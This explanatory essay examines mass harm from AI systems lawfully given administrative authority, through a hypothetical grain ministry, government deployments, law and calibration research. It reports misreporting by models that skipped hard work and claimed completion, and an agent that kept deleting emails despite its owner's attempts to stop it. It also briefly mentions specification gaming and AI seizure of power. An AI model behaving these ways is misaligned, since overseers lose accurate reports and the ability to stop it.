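# Mass harm from incompetent AI administration after lawful delegation of authority

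## What the risk is and how it differs from misaligned goals

Incompetent AI administration is a form of AI risk in which a government or firm lawfully hands decisions about, for example, food, electricity, welfare payments or credit to an AI system. The system works towards the goal its owners set, but large numbers of people are harmed because it is worse at the job than anyone thought. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of this kind. Writers on catastrophic AI risk have mostly worried about systems with the wrong goals and people who use AI to do damage. A country could guard against both and still suffer mass harm if the system managing its food supply misjudged the harvest.

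Suppose a country's parliament passes a law that puts an AI system in charge of grain. Each autumn the system forecasts the harvest in every district, sets how much grain the district must sell to the state, and divides what the state buys among cities, hungry districts, the reserve and export. The food ministry has given it one goal, which is for everyone to have enough to eat until the next harvest.

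The law is a *delegation*, a grant of power to decide or act, made by a body legally entitled to make it. The ministry is the *principal*, which delegates the authority and is accountable for the result. The system is an *AI administrator*, because its outputs take effect as decisions whether or not an official signs them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses "delegation" more broadly, to mean deciding who does which task and also transferring responsibility and accountability. The grain law transfers only the authority, so the ministry remains accountable for any hunger.

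### Three conditions

A case belongs to this risk when it meets three conditions:

1. A body entitled to do so granted the authority.
2. The system pursues the goal its principal meant it to pursue.
3. Harm follows because the system is less competent than its principal, and its own stated confidence, would suggest.

*Competence* here means how often the system's decisions are right under real working conditions. *Calibration* is the match between the system's stated confidence and its actual success rate. A well-calibrated system is right on 80% of the decisions it makes with 80% confidence. An overconfident system is right less often than its stated confidence implies.

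Suppose the grain system forecasts the harvest in 1,000 districts, each with 90% confidence. The ministry expects about 100 bad forecasts and stocks a reserve for 100 districts. If 300 forecasts are bad, the reserve covers a third of the need. If the stated confidence had been 70%, the forecasts would have been no better, but the ministry would have known to store three times as much or to leave the decision with its own officials. So the danger depends more on how far the forecasts fall short of what the ministry expected than on how poor they are.

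Such a gap can open without any bad intent. Suppose that during a pilot the system gets 80% of its allocations right and experienced clerks fix most of the rest, so the ministry's records show 97%. The ministry then extends the system to the whole country and lets the clerks go. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) builds a theory of delegation around this problem. It describes a delegation as a principal, an agent, a scope of permitted tasks, and a corrector who reviews some of the outputs and fixes them. The records then give two success rates, one before correction and one after. Only the rate before correction should justify giving the agent authority, because the rate after correction also depends on the corrector's diligence.

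### Seizure, misuse and a badly written goal

The grain system could also starve people by seizing power that no law granted it, for example by copying itself to servers outside the ministry's reach and locking officials out of the grain accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise separates loss of control from unreliability. It reserves "loss of control" for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and lists invented information, faulty code and misleading advice as reliability failures. It adds that AI agents, which act without step-by-step instruction, make reliability failures more dangerous because people have less chance to intervene before the harm occurs.

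In a case of misuse, a minister might order the system to withhold grain from a province that voted against him. The system does its job well, and the minister intends the hunger that results.

A badly specified goal is harder to distinguish from incompetence. Suppose the ministry told the system to "minimise reported shortages", and the system lengthens the reporting form because it finds that districts then report fewer of them. This satisfies the instruction as written but not what the ministry meant. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls this specification gaming and treats it as a source of misaligned goals, meaning aims that differ from those the principal intended. A rough test is whether the outcome improves when the system becomes more capable but keeps the same aim. If it shares the ministry's aim, it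 will feed more people as its forecasts improve, but if it aims to minimise reported shortages, it will hide more hunger.

The distinction between incompetence and misaligned goals goes back at least to Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), which defines an AI as aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. An assistant who buys someone apples, mistakenly believing they prefer apples to oranges, is still aligned. More knowledge would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned.

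Automated systems have already killed people while doing what their designers intended. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a program that pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be pitched up too steeply. On two flights, failed sensors gave it false readings, the pilots could not stop it, and more than 300 people died. The program was not AI in the usual sense, but the crashes are a close analogy for this risk.

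Shah and colleagues call such cases mistakes, meaning that the system causes harm without knowing that its outputs will do so. Their example is an AI that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classifies similar cases as accidents and lists insufficient capability and missing information among the causes. The mistakes category fits administration imperfectly, because Shah and colleagues define a mistake as a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm, while an AI administering grain supplies would err through thousands of orders over several months.

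They also think mistakes are significantly less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works when there is no adversary. This is a serious argument, but by severe harm they mean harm to humanity at large, which might not include a famine in one country. One of the remedies they list is to keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes, which the grain law fails to do.

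### Where the lines blur

So far the system's goal has been a sentence that the ministry wrote. Real AI systems get the goals they act on from training, in which developers reward some outputs and not others, and this makes incompetence much harder to separate from misaligned goals.

*AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, an essay on the blog Thing of Things, illustrates the difficulty of telling the two apart with a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be unable to aim, or it may have learned to shoot people in hats because every soldier in its training data wore one and no civilian did. The essay explains AI "hallucinations", or invented facts, in the same way. In training, a guess is sometimes right and earns a reward, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A grain system rewarded in training for complete forecasts could likewise invent a figure for a district that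 had sent no data, and the ministry would see what looked like an ordinary forecasting error.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) offers some evidence for this from daily use of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on long and difficult tasks. The models skipped the harder parts, understated problems and said they had finished. When asked directly whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically replied at once that they had not. The essay attributes this to the way developers reward work that is hard to check, and finds no sign of intentional sabotage or a coherent rival goal. The evidence is largely one heavy user's experience with models that have since been replaced, and the essay gave a 70% chance that these exact behaviours would be much rarer within a year. It expected similar trouble to last longest on tasks that are hardest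 to check. Grain allocation is such a task, because nobody knows the right answer until the following summer.

Whether the invented district figure counts as incompetence or misalignment depends on the definition. Shah and colleagues count a harm as misalignment when its cause lies in the system or its training, even if the system could not describe that cause. One example is a lending model that rejects minority applicants because of statistical bias. If the harm depends on facts that nobody gave the system, they call it a mistake, as when an AI tells a joke about death to a user who is at a funeral. By that rule, the invented figure is misalignment, and an allocation that relied on a warehouse whose stock had rotted without anyone reporting it is a mistake. Under Christiano's definition, an aligned assistant could have made both errors.

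Missing data and a trained habit of guessing are still worth distinguishing, because the remedies differ. If the system lacks data, the ministry can send surveyors. If training taught it to guess, its developers have to start rewarding it for leaving unknown figures blank. A ministry that confuses the two problems may buy a more capable model with the same habit, and get invented figures that are harder to spot. A workable boundary for the second condition would include a system that guesses while trying to feed people, but exclude one that has come to value looking successful over feeding people, because that is a misaligned goal. Redwood's examples are close to this boundary.

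Calling every failure misalignment can also lead people to look for the cause in a system's goals when it lies elsewhere. An online post titled *Is every undesired behavior an AI system exhibits "misalignment", regardless of the cause?* describes a hypothetical failure of a navigation app. Seven collisions block an icy road out of a ski resort, and the app diverts drivers onto a county road that can carry 400 vehicles an hour. It checks that limit separately for each collision, so in principle it can send 2,800 an hour. Within two hours 5,000 vehicles have taken the road, and hundreds of people spend the night in the snow. The road has no phone reception, so the app gets no data about the jam and keeps sending cars. The app's goal was fine, and an inquiry into it would have missed the actual fault, which was that the engineers had included a check for each collision but none for the total.

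Experiments give a partial idea of which failures to expect. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same questions and tasks to several 2025 models, generally at least 30 times each. They split the errors into bias, a steady pull towards one wrong answer, and variance, a scatter among answers:

error = bias² + variance

On science questions, coding tasks and safety questionnaires, the share of error due to variance grew as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions and, in a noisier trend, less consistent on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

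This is a reason to take incompetence seriously, but bias in their sense need not mean a wrong goal. If a system overestimates every grain harvest by a fifth, its error is entirely bias, though its goal may be exactly the same as the ministry's. Such consistent overestimates are also more dangerous to a food supply than scattered errors, because they leave no district with a surplus to cover another's shortfall.

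### Neighbouring accounts

Three existing accounts of AI catastrophe come close to this one. The closest in spirit is *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. He argues that disaster is most likely to come from "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong, and that much less of the danger comes from scheming, in which an AI deliberately deceives its overseers. In his story, a laboratory asks an early, roughly human-level AI how to make a far more powerful one safe. The AI gives a plausible answer that nobody can test without building the dangerous system, so the laboratory convinces itself that the problem is solved and goes ahead. Asking the AI to criticise its own proposal may not help, because it is easier to find arguments that sound good to a particular group of researchers than to find a real solution.

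Wentworth offers this as a judgement about probabilities, without measurements. The misplaced trust in unchecked work that he describes also applies to administration, but the harm comes about differently. In his account, the catastrophe comes from the stronger AI that people build because they believed the slop, whereas a bad grain allocation starves people directly. The harvest and the winter also show whether the allocation was sound, although the result arrives late.

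*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026), an essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), attributes the incompetence to people. It criticises most takeover stories for pitting a brilliant AI against a fairly capable civilisation, and considers what a moderately capable AI could do to a civilisation that handles new technology badly. Its AIs may have plainly bad goals and pursue them more or less openly, while officials ignore the warnings or help. The grain system, by contrast, has a good goal and poor ability, though it too would do most damage under a government that ignores warnings. One incident the essay cites is closer to the grain system than its own scenarios are. A director of alignment at Meta connected an AI agent to her real email account, as she had every right to do. It began deleting messages and continued despite her attempts to stop it, and she had to run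 to her computer to halt it by hand.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a different risk, in which people lose influence because AI does its work too well. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought to run. As AI outcompetes people at work and decision-making, that dependence fades, and institutions lose their reason to look after people. Losing influence in one area leads to losing it in others, since economic power brings political influence. Eventually, in this account, humanity can no longer steer its own affairs, possibly for good. This can happen without any single system failing, whereas incompetent administration requires a particular system to fail at a particular task. Both could still occur in one country. Kulveit and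 colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose out to those that give it up, and the same pressure would push a ministry to delegate early and dismiss the clerks who could have caught the errors.

### From grant to correction

One season in the imaginary country shows how such a failure would unfold. The *grant of authority* comes when parliament passes the grain law on the strength of a pilot in which clerks had corrected the system's mistakes. The system then needs *information*, and officials in one district, anxious to look productive, report healthy fields. Its *judgement*, based on those reports, is a forecast of 100,000 tonnes with 90% confidence, but the true harvest is 75,000. The *action* follows in October, when the system orders the district to keep the 70,000 tonnes it needs to feed itself and sell the other 30,000.

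That leaves the district with 45,000 tonnes, enough for less than eight months. The ministry's accounts look healthy through the winter because deliveries arrive on schedule, as they could in the Chinese famine of 1959–61 while villages starved. This is the *delayed feedback*, the time between an action and its effect reaching whoever decides. The *harm* begins in late May, when the barns are empty and the next harvest is four months off. *Correction* requires someone who notices, someone with the power to overrule the system, and grain close enough to send. The ministry may have switched the system off by June, but it can no longer send the district the 30,000 tonnes that went abroad in November.

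## How governments hand decisions to AI systems

Real governments usually hand decisions to AI systems in smaller steps than the imaginary parliament, which put its grain system in charge with a single vote. Some of these steps need no vote. In the process, an official can keep *formal authority*, the legal power to make a decision, while losing *actual control*, the ability to change what happens.

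| Step | What happens to a grain quota | Formal authority | Actual control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The system suggests a quota, and an official compares it with her own estimate | The official | The official |
| Default | The suggested quota takes effect unless the official justifies a change in writing | The official | Shared, since the system settles whatever she does not contest |
| Bulk approval | The official signs 1,000 quotas in a day | The official | The system, apart from a few quotas that look odd |
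| Acting alone | The system sends the quota to the district itself | The system, under the grain law | The system, until the ministry suspends it |

An official who signs 1,000 quotas in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. She has the authority to reject any of them, but no time to find out which are wrong. Her ministry could easily miss that she has gone from setting quotas to approving the system's, because the law and her job title are the same as before. The ministry also can't tell much from how many quotas she alters, since a rate of 1% may mean that the system is very good or that she has stopped checking. Officials who no longer make their own estimates also lose the skill, which makes it harder to return to an earlier stage of delegation.

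### The United Arab Emirates

On 23 April 2026 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that within two years half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI, meaning systems built from AI agents. The official announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, gives the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making", which would be the last of the four steps. During that time the government will assess ministers, directors general and whole ministries on their ability to adopt the change, their speed and their mastery of AI tools. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* quotes a post by the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, that also lists "quality of implementation" as a criterion.

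In May the cabinet approved the first package of services to convert, covering services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. According to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, each ministry forms a team under its own minister, and the team sets its own targets and the indicators for judging them. The government also launched its first four AI agents that month. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes one that supports procurement teams, one that helps verify data in tax audits, one that finds information for staff who deal with the public, and one that helps technicians with computer problems. As described, all four are close to the advice step.

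In June, 50 UAE federal bodies began 90-day sprints to choose a service, redesign it around AI and plan its introduction. By September, services had been surveyed and priorities set in the first phase, but the projects ministries had submitted had not yet been launched, Middle East AI News reported. That month the cabinet launched 32 AI advisers, which assess the policies and laws it is considering and make recommendations. Ministers also approved an AI-supported system for issuing cabinet decisions, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. On 25 November they approved an agentic AI strategy and FedAI, a shared platform for ministries to build and run their agents. An assistant called Mira, which will let people request government services in their own words, is due in March 2027, according to Gulf News'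 *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026).

By late 2026, the working systems that the government had described mostly advised or assisted officials. Besides the four agents and the cabinet's advisers, they included about 140 AI assistants at the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs, according to Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government* (2026). In *UAE's next AI leap* (2026), Gokulan reports that 17 technology partners have joined FedAI and lists the strategy's targets, but does not say how many services have been converted. The emirate of Dubai has its own programme, which in October set out to assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 government bodies, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026). The OECD's incident monitor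 classes the federal plan as a hazard, meaning that it could plausibly lead to harm, but its entry, *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (2026), records no actual harm.

### Rulemaking in the United States

The United States government has begun using AI to write regulations. Congress passes laws in general terms, and federal agencies fill in the details with binding rules on matters such as vehicle safety and air pollution. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take and respond to public comments, and explain its final choice.

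The Department of Transportation has reportedly been planning to have Google's Gemini model write proposed rules, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). *Some First Principles* also mentions a Treasury tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents. Senior transportation officials hoped for drafts "in a matter of minutes or even seconds", according to a post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. The department's top lawyer said "We don't need the perfect rule" and "We want good enough", according to Streetsblog California's *Government by AI?* (2026).

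Formally this is advice, because officials still issue the rule. But according to the campaign group Public Citizen, one employee said the department's rule-writers would now only proofread Gemini's drafts. If so, the department would be much closer to bulk approval, because a proofreader can catch a wrong date but will rarely reconsider what the rule should require. Public Citizen also describes a reported plan for a tool called SweetREX, which could find rules to abolish, draft the proposal, analyse hundreds of thousands of comments and write the final rule. Each agency would choose whether a person had to approve the result.

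US government agencies already use AI to read public comments. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a generative AI tool that judges whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule, and that the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments and detect their sentiment. This sorting affects what officials see. If an engineer writes three polite pages on why a new brake standard will fail in cold weather, and the tool files them under "supports", the official who answers objections may never read them.

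In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister. Diella had until then been a virtual assistant on the government's online portal. Rama promised that it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and rid them of corruption. The title alone does not give Diella control over tenders, which it would have only once its ranking of the bids determined who won.

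### What the law requires

Since long before AI, legislatures have delegated decisions to agencies that know more about drugs or aircraft than any legislator does, and have used administrative law to keep those agencies accountable. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, considers what people who delegate to AI could learn from American administrative law. He focuses mainly on using AI to govern AI, but the doctrines apply to federal agencies generally.

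When Congress delegates power to an agency, it has to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and on questions of major importance it has to delegate explicitly. Caputo suggests similar limits for AI, with people largely keeping some decisions for themselves, such as how the military may use autonomous systems. The grain system's goal of feeding everyone would probably count as an intelligible principle, since American courts have accepted vaguer ones. But the goal does not cover whether the system may let one district go short of grain to save another. That looks like a major question, which parliament would have to settle in the law.

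An agency must also give its real reasons for what it does, and a court will not accept a justification that the agency's lawyers thought up afterwards. This standard is hard for a language model to meet, because it can write a fluent explanation of a quota that has little to do with how it produced the figure. Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, told Lee that people generally cannot understand how most current systems reach their conclusions. But Caputo thinks that monitoring a model's written reasoning and studying its internal workings could eventually give people more insight into an AI's decisions than they can get into a human official's.

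Courts examine an agency's reasons for a rule through "hard look" review. A judge can strike down the rule if the agency ignored an important part of the problem, considered factors that Congress did not want it to consider, contradicted its own evidence or reached an implausible conclusion, but not merely because a better rule was possible. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that AI-written rules may be especially prone to such errors, and that an agency that bases a rule on a model has to provide a "full analytical defense" of it. A judge reviewing the grain quotas could therefore ask whether the system allowed for local officials who exaggerate their harvests, and how accurate its past forecasts were. The question about forecasts is the closest these doctrines come to a test of competence.

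If AI summarises every comment and drafts every reply, an agency can satisfy such procedures without any official considering the objections, as another post on Notice & Comment points out. The post also gives the counterargument that human officials often become attached to a proposal before the public has seen it. Judicial review is also slow, and the grain could be gone before a court ruled.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. The right does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with safeguards, or the person consents. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply when an official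 has formal authority over a decision but signs whatever the system proposes.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess who is eligible for public benefits or serve as safety components in electricity supply. Developers have to test these systems, state how accurate they are and design them so that people can oversee them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits.

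### Why authority can outrun tested competence

OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* (2026) reports that officials from several governments think agentic AI is developing faster than the arrangements for governing it. A government could respond by waiting for test results before it extends a system's authority, but several pressures discourage this.

Adoption is much easier to measure than error. The UAE can count its converted services every month, but to learn how often a converted service gets decisions wrong, a ministry has to recheck a sample by hand and, for something like a grain quota, wait for the harvest. Officials whose careers depend on the count have good reason to convert first and check later. Aletihad reports that training in agentic AI will directly affect promotions, appointments and appraisals. Two central bodies, the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court,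 have raised their own targets from 50% to 75% and created awards for staff who build effective agents, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment*. The November strategy does set a quality target, a 90% improvement in the accuracy of government outputs, but ministries can verify it only if they measured their error rates before converting.

Rivalry between countries adds to the hurry. At the UAE government's retreat in May, the country's minister for AI, Omar Sultan Al Olama, said that early adopters would lead international rankings and governments that fell behind risked a widening gap in capability. A minister who believes this will be reluctant to spend a year on testing.

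An AI system saves the most money when it replaces the people who used to do the job, but those people are also best able to tell when it is wrong. Speakers at an event covered by Government Executive (2025) worried that officials would rely on an AI's answer because it seemed confident, and that skilled staff were leaving the federal government faster than others were joining. A ministry that discovers a high error rate after its staff have gone may have nobody to take the work back.

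Early success can also mislead governments. Middle East AI News' *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities* lists the criteria for choosing which operations to convert, including a high volume of transactions, clearly documented procedures and up-to-date data. It makes sense to start with such work, but good results there are weak evidence of how a system will handle harder cases. Suppose a system gets 99% of routine cases right and 60% of unusual ones. A pilot limited to routine cases will show about one error in 100. If the ministry then extends the system to work in which half the cases are unusual, it will get about 20 in 100 wrong. The UAE plan calls for a phased rollout with continuous performance assessment, which could reveal such a drop if ministries assess the unusual cases separately.

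### The case for delegating

A government that refuses to delegate also does harm. Someone who waits six months for a pension goes without the money, even if the official who approves it makes no mistake. An AI system could decide in minutes, apply the same rule to every applicant and never ask for a bribe. The people who configure the system or write the criteria for a tender could still be corrupt, though there would be fewer people to bribe. In rulemaking, supporters hope that AI will strengthen agencies' technical expertise and make it easier for the public to take part, according to another post on Notice & Comment.

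Human officials sometimes make poor decisions, and they caused the worst administrative disasters on record, including the Chinese famine of 1959–61. Caputo cites research suggesting that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail decisions, and that AI systems can make better diagnoses than many doctors. He adds that once someone has found a fault, it is often easier to correct in an algorithm than in a person. A ministry might need years to train 10,000 officials out of a bad habit, while a software update can change every decision overnight, although a faulty update would spread just as quickly.

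Caputo recommends limited delegation with checks. In one of his examples, an AI proposes when a developer must run a full risk evaluation of its systems, and an accountable person accepts or rejects the proposal. For the grain system, a fair trial would compare its forecasts with those of the officials it is meant to replace, in the same districts and in both good and bad years. Without such a trial, the ministry has to rely on the supplier's figures and the system's own confidence estimates.

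## How AI systems misjudge their own competence

A ministry can check a system's confidence estimates against its results. Suppose the grain system forecast last year's harvest in 1,000 districts and gave each forecast a confidence of 95%, 75% or 55%. The ministry can now count how many forecasts at each confidence level were right.

| Stated confidence | Forecasts | Right | Success rate | Gap | Share of forecasts × gap |
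|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 480 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 |
| 75% | 300 | 195 | 65% | 0.10 | 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 |
| 55% | 100 | 55 | 55% | 0 | 0.1 × 0 = 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.12. This is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and actual success. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, gives the usual formula:

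ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of forecasts in group b, N is the total number of forecasts, acc_b is the group's success rate and conf_b is its average stated confidence. An ECE of zero means the average stated confidence equals the success rate in every group.

A system can have an ECE of zero and still be little help. If the system in the table had given every district's forecast 73% confidence, and 730 of the 1,000 forecasts had been right, its calibration would have been perfect, but the ministry would have had no idea which 270 districts to check. The system would have lacked *discrimination*, the ability to tell its likely successes from its likely failures. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right forecast had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 1 means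 perfect discrimination, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The system in the table scores about 0.61.

Good calibration on average can also hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose the system states 90% confidence in its forecast for every district. It is right in 98% of 800 irrigated districts and 58% of 200 dry ones, or 900 of 1,000 overall. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, yet its forecasts are wrong in 84 of the dry districts. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that measures such as ECE, which come from testing classifiers, are increasingly insufficient for autonomous agents.

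### When a system should act

Suppose that a right decision brings a gain B, a wrong one brings a loss L, and not acting brings neither. If the chance of being right is p, the average result of acting is:

pB − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only if:

p > L / (B + L)

When a mistake does nine times as much harm as a success does good (L = 9B), the threshold for acting is a success probability of 9B / 10B, or 0.9. A system that states a confidence of 0.95 will act, because its expected gain at that confidence is 0.95B − 0.05 × 9B = 0.5B. If its true success rate is 0.7, it has applied the rule correctly but overestimated its chance of success, and the average result is 0.7B − 0.3 × 9B, a loss of 2B.

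Higher stakes raise the accuracy a system needs and make it harder to check whether the system has it. If a mistake does 99 times as much harm as a correct decision does good, the system has to be right at least 99% of the time. A system that is right only 97% of the time still has about a one in five chance of making no more than one mistake in 100 test cases, and so appearing accurate enough.

When officials could make the decision instead, the comparison should be with their decision, not with doing nothing. If they would achieve an average result of V, the threshold becomes (L + V) / (B + L). With L = 9B and V = 0.5B, it rises from 0.9 to 0.95. If the alternative is a long delay that harms people, V is negative and the threshold falls.

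The rule also lets gains in one place offset losses in another. In the example of irrigated and dry districts, with L = 9B, the system gains an average of 0.8B in each of the 800 irrigated districts and loses an average of 3.2B in each of the 200 dry ones. Both totals are 640B, so the net loss is zero. Offsetting might be acceptable for parking fines, but extra grain in an irrigated district feeds people in a dry one only if someone moves it there.

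### Agents that expected to succeed

In February 2026, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested whether AI agents could predict their own success. They took 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. A separate agent built on the same model then estimated the chance of success under several conditions:

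- Before the work, it could read the task and the existing code but could not change or run anything.
- During the work, it saw what the first agent had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- After the work, it reviewed the finished solution.
- In another version of the final review, its instructions were to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| Model | Tasks solved | Predicted before | Predicted after | Predicted after looking for bugs |
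|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average is far too high. When Gemini's stated confidence was close to 100%, it was right only about 20% of the time. Under the rule for acting with L = 9B, it would have acted in those cases and lost an average of about 7B per case.

Reviewing the finished work did not help the agents identify the failures. Their AUROC scores were 0.53 to 0.64 before the work and 0.51 to 0.58 after it, though the sample was too small to show that the drop was real. Before one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success because it might not know the exact setting to change. After seeing a plausible solution, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing finished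 work shifts attention from how hard the task was to whether the work looks reasonable.

Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% to 17% during the work, below its actual success rate. Its confidence fell about as much on the tasks it solved as on those it failed, so a supervisor who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have stopped successful attempts as well as failing ones.

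Asking the agents to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. With GPT, it lowered the estimates for successes and failures by almost the same amount. Kaddour and colleagues got better calibration by applying a statistical correction to the estimates from GPT's ordinary reviews, which cut the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.01. But such a correction raises or lowers the estimates without changing their order, so it cannot show which tasks will fail. It also needs a record of past results, and a grain ministry gets new results only once a year.

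Asking several models would not have solved the problem either. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction before the work began about whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. A ministry that consulted models from three rival suppliers could have received the same wrong prediction from each.

The study covers only programming, where tests determine whether a solution works, and Gemini solved only 22 tasks. It also used models as their developers supplied them, without training them to judge their own work. It is good evidence that capable agents can be badly overconfident, but its percentages do not apply to grain forecasts or welfare claims.

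### Reliability and capability

Another paper from February 2026, since extended to newer models, examined whether agents become more dependable as they become more capable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed from the way engineers assess aircraft and nuclear reactors and divided reliability into four dimensions:

- *Consistency* is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
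- *Robustness* is whether it copes with reworded instructions, faulty tools and changed data formats.
- *Predictability* is whether its confidence shows when it will succeed or fail.
- *Safety* is whether it keeps to its constraints, and how much harm it does when it breaks them.

One study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, running each task five times. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where an agent can change bookings and issue refunds. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on the more open-ended GAIA tasks.

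Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. They report safety separately because an average could hide the harm from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

On the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the Princeton team's public results page, the least accurate agent completes 17% of its tasks and scores 0.69 for reliability, while the most accurate completes 80% and scores 0.85. The smaller rise in reliability may come partly from how it is scored. Most agents already do well on robustness, so that third of the score has little room to rise.

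Someone deciding how much authority to grant would find the separate results for calibration and discrimination more useful. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on the tracker has an AUROC of only 0.54, barely better than chance. If a ministry had its staff review the 10% of decisions that agent was least confident about, the staff would catch little more than 10% of the mistakes.

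Some apparent overconfidence comes from faulty tests. Earlier research found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. Measured calibration was much better on these, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. A ministry that tests a system against old case files could make the same mistake, since some of the decisions in them will have been wrong.

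### Models of late 2026

By late 2026 the gap between confidence and success had narrowed for some models, but it remained large for others and varied with the kind of work. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents that answer questions from evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the ordinary version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

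*AgentTime* (2026) asked coding agents to predict their scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points. Among two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overestimated its scores, sometimes predicting more than 90% for work that scored below 50%, while Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points. Underestimation is safer when mistakes could do serious harm, but it leads a system to hand over work it could have done well. On one very difficult project, however, both newer models noticed that the work had gone badly and still predicted scores of about 70%. They actually scored 7% and 14.5%.

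In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their success on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2, a leading open model, overestimated its success by 13 to 15 percentage points. Two small models, of the kind a government might choose because they are cheap and run on its own machines, overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. A ministry that compared only those predictions would have had no reason to pay for the better model.

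The largest gap appeared in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled only 10% of the problems. That is still an impressive result for open problems, and the model tended to give higher chances to the ones it went on to solve.

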